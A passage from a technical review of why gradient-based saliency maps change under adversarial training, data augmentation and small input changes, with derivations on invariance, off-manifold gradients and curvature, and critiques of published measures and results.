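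Another possible explanation is that the numerator of ROS measures relative change. A score that moves from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a change of 10, while one that moves from 1 to 0.9 counts as 0.1. Sparse maps have many scores near zero, so small changes in the background can dominate ROS even if the bright parts of the map barely change. This may apply to Fashion-MNIST, where adversarial training made the maps much sparser.

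Sparsity may also have inflated the improvement in SSIM, which counts matching empty background as agreement. The two measures are therefore biased in opposite directions, and neither shows reliably how much steadier the maps became. The overlap of the top pixels, which Chen, Wu and colleagues used, avoids both problems and is higher with adversarial training. The worse ROS is therefore weak evidence that the maps became less stable.

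### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues tried to repair ROS by smoothing the network's internal feature maps. After the first block of layers, they inserted a step that blurs each feature map $A$ over a window of 3 by 3 cells, mixes the blurred maps with a learned 1 by 1 convolution and adds the result to the original:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

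The smoothing block is meant to blur away abrupt local changes inside the network that would otherwise make the gradients jump. SSIM under noise improved further. In all six rows, ROS was lower (better) than with adversarial training alone but still higher than with natural training. For gradients, smoothing reversed about two thirds of the worsening in ROS caused by adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, but almost none on CIFAR-10. Moving the block deeper into the CIFAR-10 network made ROS marginally worse than with no smoothing.

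Several of these differences may also be due to chance. The Gaussian filter should give the centre of its window more weight than the corners, and $\sigma$ controls by how much. Bhusal and colleagues set $\sigma$ from the width of the picture rather than the window, so $\sigma$ is 5.15 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The corners then get only 4% less weight than the centre, which makes the Gaussian filter almost the same as the mean filter, which weights all nine cells equally. Yet for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the networks with the two filters have ROS scores of 8.56 and 10.18.

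Since the two filters do nearly the same thing, much of the gap between them probably comes from variation between training runs. The rise in ROS from natural to adversarial training is larger than this gap in both Fashion-MNIST rows and for gradients on CIFAR-10, but not in the other three rows. The improvement from Gaussian smoothing is larger than the gap only for gradients on Fashion-MNIST.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked people what they thought of the maps. The 65 participants were graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each rated gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one map from each of the three networks and no indication of which was which. The ratings ran from 1 to 5:

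| | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial, Gaussian smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map explains the decision sufficiently | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Share choosing it as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants often called the natural maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete. They clearly preferred the cleaner maps, but they never saw the map of an altered picture, so the study doesn't measure stability. Anyone who uses such maps to judge a classifier should also worry that participants trusted the naturally trained networks least, although these were about ten percentage points more accurate on ordinary pictures than the other two.

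### Explanation loss before and after an attack

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, challenged the older view directly. They first trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

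Here $f$ gives the network's output. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as the output for the adversarial image $x_{\text{adv}}$ moves further from the output for the original.

To measure explanation robustness, they took pairs from a varied set of 150 pictures and searched for a small alteration that would make the first picture's Input x Gradient map resemble the second's. The explanation loss is the squared distance between the two maps. A high loss after the search means that the attack failed to bring the maps together, which they count as robustness. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

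| $\alpha$ | Robust accuracy | Loss before attack (× 10⁻⁷) | Loss after attack (× 10⁻⁷) | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 10.375 | 6.206 | 4.17 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23.57% | 16.635 | 10.640 | 6.00 | 36% |
| 1 | 28.31% | 17.271 | 10.946 | 6.33 | 37% |
| 5 | 33.98% | 18.278 | 11.469 | 6.81 | 37% |
| 10 | 34.87% | 18.643 | 11.592 | 7.05 | 38% |

The loss after the attack nearly doubles as robust accuracy rises, but the loss before the attack rises almost as much, so the higher final loss does not by itself confirm the older view. Chen, Huang and colleagues look at the absolute drop, which grows from 4.17 to 7.05, and conclude that the attack was more successful on the robust networks. The relative drop suggests that little changed, since it was 40% on the ordinary network and 38% on the most robust one. Among the adversarially trained networks, the relative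 drop rose slightly as robust accuracy improved.

The relative drop is the fairer measure because the starting distance depends on how sparse the maps are. Suppose the scores in every map add up to 1. If two maps each spread their scores evenly over 50 pixels, with none in common, the squared distance is 100 × 0.02² = 0.04. If each map uses only 5 pixels, again with none in common, it is 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. The second pair starts ten times as far apart, but its maps are no more stable. Chen, Huang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks highlight fewer pixels and that this goes with a larger starting distance.

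Even the relative drop shows only how close the attack brought a map to another picture's map, while a user of saliency maps mainly needs to know how much the map changed. A map could change completely without coming any closer to the chosen target, and it would still count as robust by this measure.

The paper's other results support the older view more than its title suggests. Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared natural training with standard adversarial training in 19 combinations of network and dataset. The explanation loss after the attack was higher with adversarial training in all 19, and the relative drop, calculated from their figures, was smaller in 17. For ResNet18, the larger network, adversarial training reduced the relative drop from 45–61% to 15–32% on the five smaller datasets, but only from 45% to 42% on ImageNet.

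One of the 19 comparisons looks faulty because the small network on Fashion-MNIST classified 74% of attacked pictures correctly but only 63% of unaltered ones, and an attack shouldn't raise accuracy. Leaving it out changes little. Adversarial training made the explanations harder to manipulate on most of these networks. The nearly constant relative drop under TRADES comes from the small network, which generally showed the least improvement.

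### Changing the explanations separately

In the second half of the paper, Chen, Huang and colleagues try to change explanation robustness without touching classification robustness. Their method, SEP, adds a term to adversarial training that measures how much random noise $\zeta$ changes the map:

$$L = L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \lambda\, \lVert e(x + \zeta) - e(x) \rVert_2^2$$

With a positive $\lambda$, training penalizes maps that change under noise. With a negative $\lambda$, it rewards them for changing. The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows, again with the relative drop added:

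| Network | Training | Robust accuracy | Loss before attack (× 10⁻⁷) | Loss after attack (× 10⁻⁷) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Adversarial only | 35.11% | 16.913 | 6.906 | 59% |
| | Change penalized | 35.25% | 3.565 | 1.269 | 64% |
| | Change rewarded | 34.86% | 19.002 | 7.590 | 60% |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial only | 29.09% | 31.959 | 21.879 | 32% |
| | Change penalized | 29.69% | 11.962 | 7.958 | 33% |
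| | Change rewarded | 29.32% | 70.159 | 36.276 | 48% |

Robust accuracy stays almost the same within each network, while the loss after the attack varies by a factor of about five or six. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue from this that classification robustness and explanation robustness are not inherently related.

Oddly, the networks trained to keep their maps steady under noise rank as the least robust, and those rewarded for changing them rank as the most robust. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest that robustness in their sense comes mainly from a large starting distance, not from maps that respond little to alterations. They checked the curvature of the explanation loss and found that the penalty reduced it, as intended. But if a network with flatter, steadier maps scores worse, the score is a poor measure of stability in the ordinary sense.

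SEP made almost no difference on the small network when measured by the relative drop. On ResNet18, rewarding change made the attack more successful, which reverses the ranking, and cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 39%. Small differences in the loss are also unreliable, because the paper gives two starting losses, 3.565 and 4.388, for what appears to be the same small network, since the accuracies match to two decimals.

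SEP shows that robust accuracy doesn't determine the explanation loss, but not that the two kinds of robustness are independent. A training term designed to separate two properties may succeed even if they are usually correlated. Without SEP, adversarial training raised both robust accuracy and the loss after the attack in all 19 comparisons.

Stable explanations can also arise without adversarial training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) showed that the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights using small batches of data, can produce them. The gains often did not extend to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights. Two networks could therefore differ in explanation robustness because of other differences in their training, even if neither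 was trained on adversarial images.

### The same question for text

In text classification, adversarial training is more literally a form of augmentation. In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) replaced words with synonyms until a network changed its prediction, added the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and trained the network again. They give the example of a positive film review that a network classifies correctly before and after the replacement. The network relies on the word "clever" in the original but on "cinema" in the altered version, even though "cinema" isn't evidence of a good film.

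They tested four networks on four tasks with two ways of choosing synonyms, which makes 32 comparisons between ordinary and adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked texts rose in all 32. Kendall's correlation between the Integrated Gradients scores for the original and altered texts behaved very differently:

| Networks | Correlation rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and convolutional network | 10 | 3 | 3 |
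| BERT and DeBERTa (transformers) | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The clearest case is BERT on a news classification task. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.8% to 30.7%, while the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.25 and the overlap of the five most important words fell from 0.48 to 0.40.

These comparisons include texts whose predicted class changed, and an explanation should change when the class does. This should favour adversarial training, which leaves fewer changed predictions, so the falling correlations are more striking. But Chen and Ji attacked each network separately. An attack may need to replace more words to change a more robust network's prediction, and those extra replacements would justify larger changes in the explanation.

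Robustness can improve without the decline. Chen and Ji's own method also trains the network to give a word and its synonym similar importance, and it raised both accuracy under attack and the correlation in all 32 comparisons.

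## Why similar predictions do not require similar gradients

A prediction depends on the logits for one image. A gradient map depends on how a logit would change if any pixel changed slightly, so it also depends on the logits for very similar images. If a network gave the same logit for every possible image and its rotated copy, its gradient maps would have to rotate with the images. Trained networks don't meet this condition, so their maps can change while their predictions stay almost the same. Some kinds of augmentation should limit these changes far more than others.

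### When the output is exactly the same

Write a picture as a list of pixel values $x$, and let a matrix $T$ carry out the alteration. Suppose that $f(Tx) = f(x)$ on an open set, which means that the equality holds for $x$ and also for every picture close enough to it. The two sides are then the same function of $x$, so their derivatives agree. By the chain rule,

$$T^\top \nabla f(Tx) = \nabla f(x)$$

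Flips, quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the edge only rearrange the pixels. Their matrices are orthogonal, meaning that $T T^\top$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by $T$ gives

$$\nabla f(Tx) = T\,\nabla f(x)$$

A saliency map is equivariant if altering the picture alters the map in the same way. For example, the output of $f = x_1 x_2$ stays the same when the two pixels swap places. Its gradient is (1, 3) for the picture (3, 1) and (3, 1) for the picture (1, 3), so the saliency scores swap places too.

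Raising the brightness adds a constant $b$ to every pixel. If $f(x + b) = f(x)$ for all pictures near $x$, differentiating gives $\nabla f(x+b) = \nabla f(x)$, so the gradient map doesn't change at all. Input x Gradient does change, because it multiplies the same gradient by different pixel values:

$$(x + b) \odot \nabla f(x+b) = x \odot \nabla f(x) + b\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The function $f = 2x_1 - x_2 - x_3$ does not change when the same amount is added to all three pixels. For the picture (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), Input x Gradient gives scores of 0.2, −0.5 and −0.2, so the second pixel has the largest absolute score. Adding 0.4 to every pixel changes the scores to 1.0, −0.9 and −0.6, so the first pixel now has the largest absolute score, but the output is still −0.5.

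Tětková and Hansen's scores for the full ResNet50 are consistent with this. Under brightness changes, plain gradients scored 0.468 and Input x Gradient only 0.330. The table shows how far two methods were above or below plain gradients for each alteration:

| | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Scaling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x Gradient | −0.138 | +0.001 | −0.011 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
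| Integrated Gradients | +0.010 | +0.194 | +0.192 | +0.082 | +0.107 | +0.081 |

Input x Gradient falls clearly behind only under brightness changes. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the pixel values, and its usual advantage over plain gradients almost disappears under brightness changes. The multiplication is therefore a plausible cause of both results, though Tětková and Hansen didn't test this. A simple test would multiply every pixel by a constant $c$ instead of adding a constant. If the model's output doesn't change under this scaling, the gradient is divided by $c$, and Input x Gradient stays exactly the same.

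The plain-gradient score of 0.468 also shows that the ResNet50 is far from exactly invariant, since an exactly invariant network would have scored at least 1. Part of the shortfall may come from pixels that reached the limits of the brightness range and could not change further.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found the same weakness with a different test. They added a constant shift to the input data in a way that did not affect the model, yet many explanation methods gave different maps. They proposed that a saliency method should respond to such a transformation only as much as the model does, and called this requirement input invariance.

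### Measures and guarantees for exact invariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar generalize the derivation to groups of transformations. A group is a set that contains the inverse of each of its members and every combination of them, such as the four quarter turns. For a group $G$ and an explanation $e$, they define two scores:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, e(x)\big] \qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big]$$

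The similarity $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores, and its best possible value is 1. For saliency maps, the relevant score is Equiv.

Each group includes the identity, which leaves the picture unchanged and always contributes a similarity of 1. This inflates the score for small groups. If a method returned the nine-pixel map from the first section for both the original and the flipped picture, the cosine between that map and the correct, flipped one would be 0.05. The average over the group of two would still be 0.53, even though the method failed completely. With the 100 shifts used on pictures of clothes, the identity has little effect on the score.

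Their guarantees apply to models that are exactly invariant:

| Explanation method | Condition on the transformation | Condition on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Orthogonal | No baseline needed |
| Input x Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Only rearranges the pixels | Unchanged by the transformation |
| Replacing one pixel at a time with its baseline value | Only rearranges the pixels | Unchanged by the transformation |

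The second row needs the stricter condition because multiplying pixel by pixel doesn't commute with mixing pixels together. Flips and quarter turns leave a black baseline unchanged. Adding brightness turns it grey, so the guarantee doesn't cover brightness changes.

The experiments matched the theory. Crabbé and van der Schaar built exactly invariant models for heartbeats, molecules, 3D point clouds, film reviews and pictures of clothes. GradientSHAP and a method that shuffles features were not equivariant, because they use random baselines that the transformations change.

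### When the output is only almost the same

An augmented network is at best approximately invariant. Let $d(x) = f(Tx) - f(x)$ be its invariance error, the amount by which the logit changes. For an orthogonal $T$, differentiating $d$ gives

$$\big\lVert \nabla f(Tx) - T\,\nabla f(x) \big\rVert = \lVert \nabla d(x) \rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the map of the altered picture and the map one should expect. It depends on how quickly the invariance error changes from one picture to the next, not on how large the error is. An error can be tiny everywhere and still change quickly.

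The functions $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01. The first has a slope of 1 everywhere. The slope of the second is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which falls from its maximum of 11 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of −9 at about $x = 0.00314$. The two functions would look almost identical in a test that compared only their outputs, but a saliency map for the second would reverse its sign over a distance too small to notice.

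Such jumps require a sharply curved function. Suppose that along some line the error is never larger than $\varepsilon$ and its second derivative never larger than $K$. Taylor's theorem over a step $h$ in each direction limits the slope of the error to at most $\varepsilon/h + Kh/2$. Choosing the best $h$ gives

$$|d'| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon K}$$

In the sine example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 10{,}000$, so the limit on the difference in slopes is about 14, and the actual maximum is 10. If $K$ were 1, the slopes could differ by at most 0.14. Near-invariance therefore guarantees nearly equivariant gradients if the function is smooth enough and the near-invariance holds in every direction around the picture. Ordinary ReLU networks aren't smooth enough, because a ReLU has a sharp corner at zero.

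Crabbé and van der Schaar trained image classifiers whose architecture strongly favours invariance to rotations and reflections but doesn't enforce it. The outputs stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients lost their equivariance. They also took convolutional networks that classify heartbeats and clothes, removed the layer that makes such networks exactly invariant to shifts, and trained one version with random shifts and one without. The version trained with shifts was almost invariant, but its saliency maps still fell significantly short of shifting with the input. They plot results for both versions but draw no conclusion about whether augmentation made the maps steadier. They advise against assuming a linear relationship between a model's invariance and the equivariance of its explanations.

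"Almost invariant" is a generous description, because they measured invariance by the cosine between the two lists of class probabilities. In a two-class classifier, probabilities of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.80, 0.20) have a cosine of 0.98, even though the difference between the logits falls from 2.9 to 1.4. Gradient maps usually start from logits, and the logits of some of these networks may have been less invariant than the cosine suggests.

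Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, measured logits and saliency maps together. They trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits with quarter turns or with wrap-around shifts to three positions. All the networks had augmentation. One kind had nothing else, a second also had a penalty on differences between the logits of a picture and its altered copy, and a third shared weights in a way that makes it exactly invariant. The logit error is half the squared distance between the two lists of logits:

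| Alteration | Training | Accuracy | Logit error | Similarity of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| | With logit penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| | Exact invariance | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Augmentation only | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| | With logit penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| | Exact invariance | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |

The networks trained with augmentation alone were almost as accurate as the exactly invariant ones, but their maps for different orientations had little in common. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that such a network learns a separate set of features for each orientation. In the network's last hidden layer, different orientations of the same digit were often far apart, though still within the region for the correct class.

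These results have more to do with large logit errors that barely show up in the class probabilities than with tiny errors that have steep slopes. A logit error of 98.6 corresponds to a distance of about 14 between the two copies' logits. Once the correct class's logit is 10 higher than that of its only close competitor, its probability is above 0.9999, and increasing the gap to 20 makes no visible difference. The usual training loss is then close to zero for both copies, so augmentation puts almost no pressure on the network to bring their logits together.

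The maps in this study kept only pixels with at least 90% of the maximum score and were then slightly blurred. Comparing so few pixels is a strict test, and the complete maps may have been more alike. Moskalev and colleagues chose the 0.95 similarity as a target and strengthened the penalty until they reached it. They found that this lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points for quarter turns and 3.1 for shifts. The penalty also made the networks less sensitive to input changes of any kind, which partly explains why the maps became steadier.

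### When the invariance holds only for realistic pictures

Even exact invariance isn't enough if it holds only for pictures that occur in practice, because the derivation above needs equality for every picture near $x$, including unrealistic ones. Realistic photographs fill a very thin region of the space of all possible pixel combinations. Researchers call this region the data manifold, and they call directions that lead out of it off-manifold.

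Consider a network with three inputs:

$$f = x_1 + h(x_3)\,x_2$$

Let $x_1$ be the evidence for "dog", $x_3$ the brightness, and $x_2$ the strength of some pattern that never appears in photographs, so that $x_2 = 0$ in all the data. The output is then exactly $x_1$, whatever the brightness. The gradient at any realistic picture is

$$\nabla f = \big(1,\; h(x_3),\; 0\big)$$

If $h(x_3) = 10x_3 - 5$, the gradient is (1, −5, 0) for a dark picture with $x_3 = 0$ and (1, 5, 0) for a bright one with $x_3 = 1$. The entry largest in magnitude changes sign, although brightness has no effect on the prediction. Training on brighter and darker copies can't correct this, because $x_2$ is still zero in every copy, so the loss is the same for any $h$.

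*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the data lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold in a $D$-dimensional space, then for any classifier there is another with identical outputs on the manifold and almost any chosen gradient map. After suitable rescaling, the average squared error between the new map and the chosen target is at most $d/D$. For 10-dimensional data in 1,024-pixel images, this bound is about 0.01.

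Anders and colleagues' simplest example is a bank that decides on loans with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score changes no decision, since the bracket is always zero. But the gradient becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks irrelevant. They propose keeping only the part of the saliency map that points along the data manifold, which made maps much harder to manipulate. This requires an estimate of the manifold, which is harder to obtain for photographs than for the bank's data.

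A bank that builds such a classifier does so on purpose, but ordinary training can also leave large off-manifold gradients, as Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They constructed a problem on which the trained classifier makes no errors, yet its gradient points along the manifold for almost half of the data and at right angles to it for almost all the rest. They also generated images of digits from a model with ten adjustable dimensions, so that the true manifold was known. On their measure of alignment, a gradient that lies entirely along the manifold scores 1, and a random direction scores about 0.1. An ordinary network scored 0.31, which leaves about 90% of the gradient's squared length off the manifold. The alignment rose early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. An adversarially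 trained network scored 0.68.

Ordinary training does little to stabilize the off-manifold component of a gradient, because that component has no effect on predictions for real images. A gradient that lies along the manifold can also change from one realistic direction to another.

By a simple count, augmentation removes little of this freedom. Small rotations change a picture's pixels along only one direction, so perfect invariance to them requires only that the gradient have no component in that direction. That is one condition on the 150,528 entries of an ImageNet gradient. Brightness and saturation add one condition each. This count overstates the remaining freedom, since all pictures share the same weights and changing them for one picture affects the others. It is still a reason to expect little from TrivialAugment, in line with what Tětková and Hansen saw.

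Random noise in every pixel is different because it moves pictures in all directions at once. In the example, suppose that training adds noise to $x_2$ with a variance of $\sigma^2$, and that the loss is the squared difference between the output and a target $y$. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 + h(x_3)\,x_2 - y)^2\big] = (x_1 - y)^2 + \sigma^2 h(x_3)^2$$

The second term penalizes $h$ directly and is zero only if $h$ is zero. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $h = 5$, it is 0.25. With the logarithmic loss that classifiers normally use, the penalty for two classes is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\sigma^2h^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class. For the same $\sigma$ and $h$, this is 0.031 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.006 at $p = 0.95$, so noise suppresses these slopes less once the network is confident.

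Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) support this account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They point out that training with unlimited samples of random noise is equivalent to penalizing the size of the gradient. This penalty acts equally in all directions, but the classification loss counteracts it only along the manifold, where slopes are needed to tell classes apart. They also proved that, for very small noise, a network is robust to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradients lie along the manifold. In their experiments, networks trained with noise became more robust off the manifold than on it.

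In theory, augmentation can produce invariance off the manifold in ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks that start from different random weights. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves that if the networks are infinitely wide and train on every transformed version of every picture, the average is equivariant for all inputs, realistic or not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of ordinary width, random augmentation and standard training in small batches. The averages match because for every network that gives some output for a picture, an equally likely network gives that output for the mirror image. In the three-input example, each network could have its own $h$, but the average $h$ would be the same at every brightness.

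The derivation at the start of this section implies that the gradient of such an averaged classifier would be exactly equivariant under flips and quarter turns. This doesn't apply to the individual networks in the ensemble, though, and most developers explain a single network. A small ensemble would also only approximate the average.

Evidence indicates that a single network's invariance depends on the data. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that, on CIFAR-10, augmentation made networks invariant to shifts mainly for pictures prepared in the same way as the training pictures. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended digits into pictures of clothes, the invariance networks had learned from augmentation deteriorated rapidly, even after a slight change.

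### When the alteration mixes pixels

The derivation also requires an orthogonal transformation, which rules out most rotations, because interpolation averages neighbouring pixels and loses fine detail. The equation before the final step still holds:

$$T^\top \nabla f(Tx) = \nabla f(x)$$

But $T^\top$ can now map some nonzero patterns to zero, and $\nabla f(Tx)$ can contain any amount of such a pattern without affecting the equation.

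Shifting a ring of four pixels by half a pixel makes each new pixel the average of two neighbours. Both $T$ and $T^\top$ map the pattern $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ to zero, so the equation still holds if any multiple of this pattern is added to the gradient at the shifted picture. The gradient at the original picture cannot contain any of the pattern, because adding it to the original doesn't change the shifted picture or, by invariance, the output. The two gradient maps can therefore differ by any multiple of the pattern, even if the network gives the same output for every original and its shifted copy.

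The equation also constrains slightly coarser patterns, but it still prevents the maps from matching. Half-pixel averaging halves the strength of a pattern that repeats every three pixels, so the gradient at the shifted picture must contain that pattern at twice its original strength to satisfy the equation.

The freedom would disappear if the network were also invariant when the shifted picture is shifted again. Training usually applies each alteration to the original picture only once, so it doesn't impose this second invariance. Rotation also leaves black corners in the frame. If those pixels are black in every rotated copy, the training data provide no direct information about how the output should respond to changes in them.

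Interpolation can't be the main cause of instability in general. Moskalev and colleagues used exact quarter turns, which need no interpolation, and the similarity of the saliency maps was still only 0.17.

### Curvature

The pictures to which a network gives the same logit value form a surface in the space of all pictures, and the gradient is always perpendicular to that surface. The gradient hardly turns as a picture moves along a nearly flat surface, but if the surface bends sharply, even a small move along it can turn the gradient a lot without changing the logit.

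Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for barely visible changes to a picture that would keep the output of a VGG-16 almost constant while turning its saliency map into that of another picture, such as a dog's map into a cat's. They succeeded with all six explanation methods they tried, on 100 pictures each. No prediction changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. An ordinary rotation wouldn't necessarily disrupt the map in this way, but the attacks show that very small changes to normal pictures can.

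They then proved a limit on the effect for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU with an adjustable sharpness $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta s}\big)$$

For two pictures $p$ and $p_0$ with the same logit, the gradient maps $n$, rescaled to a length of 1, satisfy

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

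Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby, $d_g$ is the distance between the pictures along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes useless.

Bhusal and colleagues give a simpler bound for a single unit $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is its list of weights and $H$ its activation function:

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \max|H''|\; \lVert w \rVert^2\; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

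For softplus, the second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals $\beta/4$. Suppose that $w$ has a length of 1 and the input moves by 0.1 along it, taking $w \cdot x$ from −0.05 to 0.05:

| Activation | Change in output | Change in gradient | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.05 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 0.05 | 0.987 | 2.5 |
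| ReLU | 0.05 | 1 | none |

The output changes by the same amount in every row, while the change in the gradient varies by a factor of 40. Doubling the weights would make the bound four times as large. The bound for Integrated Gradients has an extra term for the slope of $H$ and also grows with the distance from the baseline.

A single unit can't reproduce the main problem, though, because its gradient always points along $w$. The map becomes stronger or weaker but its pattern stays the same, so two maps would correlate perfectly. The pattern can change only when several units combine. The function $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ shows this. For the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), the output is 1.00, but the gradient moves entirely from the first pixel to the second. With a softplus of $\beta = 1$ in place of the ReLU, the first pixel's share would fall only from 0.5025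 to 0.4975.

Dombrowski and colleagues recommend using such a replacement to compute the map, with $\beta$ around 1, while the original network still makes the prediction. This recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures and made new attacks much harder. However, the smoothed map describes a different network from the one making the prediction. In the $\max$ example, it gives the two pixels nearly equal credit, although the actual output depends on only one of them at a time. Some users may prefer that answer because the other pixel is almost as strong.

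If curvature also matters for ordinary alterations, pictures whose maps change a lot under tiny perturbations should also tend to have maps that do not shift with the picture. Crabbé and van der Schaar found a weak tendency of this kind in their heartbeat network trained with shifts. The correlation between the two kinds of stability ranged in absolute value from 0.23, for a method that removes one input at a time, to 0.62, for Integrated Gradients.

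### Which augmentations should help

These arguments make different predictions about training:

| Source of instability | What should help | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Logits differ between copies | Matching the logits, as well as the class | Moskalev and colleagues' penalty, which worked but cost accuracy |
| Large slopes off the data manifold | Noise in every pixel, much more than rotation or brightness changes | Srinivas and colleagues, who measured off-manifold robustness but not the stability of maps under rotation |
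| Interpolation | Flips, quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts, more than rotation by small angles | No comparison within one network |
| Curvature | Small changes in many directions, or smoother activations | Dombrowski and colleagues, who smoothed the explanation but not the training |

The second and most surprising prediction is that training on noisy pictures may steady gradient maps under rotation more than training on rotated pictures does. No one appears to have published the experiment, which would require training the same network with noise, with rotations and with neither, then testing all three on rotated pictures. The closest evidence comes from *SAFARI*, in which a gradient penalty, roughly equivalent to training with noise, made serious changes to the map rarer under random alterations, though these didn't include rotations.

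MixUp might also reduce curvature, because it trains the network to change its prediction gradually from one label to another along the straight line between two pictures.

Even perfect augmentation would not make Input x Gradient robust to added brightness $b$. The extra term $b\,\nabla f(x)$ remains when the network is exactly invariant, and removing it requires a different explanation method or a baseline that brightens with the image.

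## Causes inside the network and in the explanation method

A saliency map can also change while the prediction stays the same for reasons other than off-manifold slopes and curvature. The prediction may be so confident that it barely changes when the evidence weakens. The network may have switched to different evidence, or its downsampling layers may have left a pattern in the gradient. The explanation method can also add instability of its own or hide instability in the network.

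### Confident predictions hide changes

With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin $m$, the difference between the two logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

If the margin falls from 8 to 6, the network has lost a quarter of its evidence for "dog", but the probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975. The same drop starting from a margin of 2 would cut the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. An experimenter who checks only the class or the probability will therefore treat the network's output as unchanged for many pairs of pictures, even though the logits, which most saliency maps are computed from, have changed considerably.

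Softmax also cancels any term that all the logits share. Suppose the "dog" logit is $x_1 + s(x)$ and the "cat" logit is $s(x)$, where $s$ is any function of the picture. The margin is then $x_1$, so the probabilities don't depend on $s$, but the gradient of the "dog" logit includes the gradient of $s$. The "dog" logit's saliency map can therefore change completely while every probability stays the same. Moskalev and colleagues give this property as the reason their logit error is a stricter measure than a comparison of probabilities.

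Both ideas are easy to test. The experimenter can sort pairs of pictures by how much the margin changed. If the maps differ as much when the margin is steady as when it falls by 2, saturation isn't the cause. The experimenter can also draw the maps from the margin instead of the logit, which would remove the influence of $s$.

Saturation probably explains little of the ImageNet result. The label smoothing in Tětková and Hansen's recipe keeps the target probability at about 0.9, where the margin over all other classes combined, $\log(p/(1-p))$, is 2.2. Reducing that margin by 2 would lower the probability to 0.55, which would have been obvious in the predictions. A shared term like $s$ could still have contributed to the unstable gradient maps.

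### Several routes to the same answer

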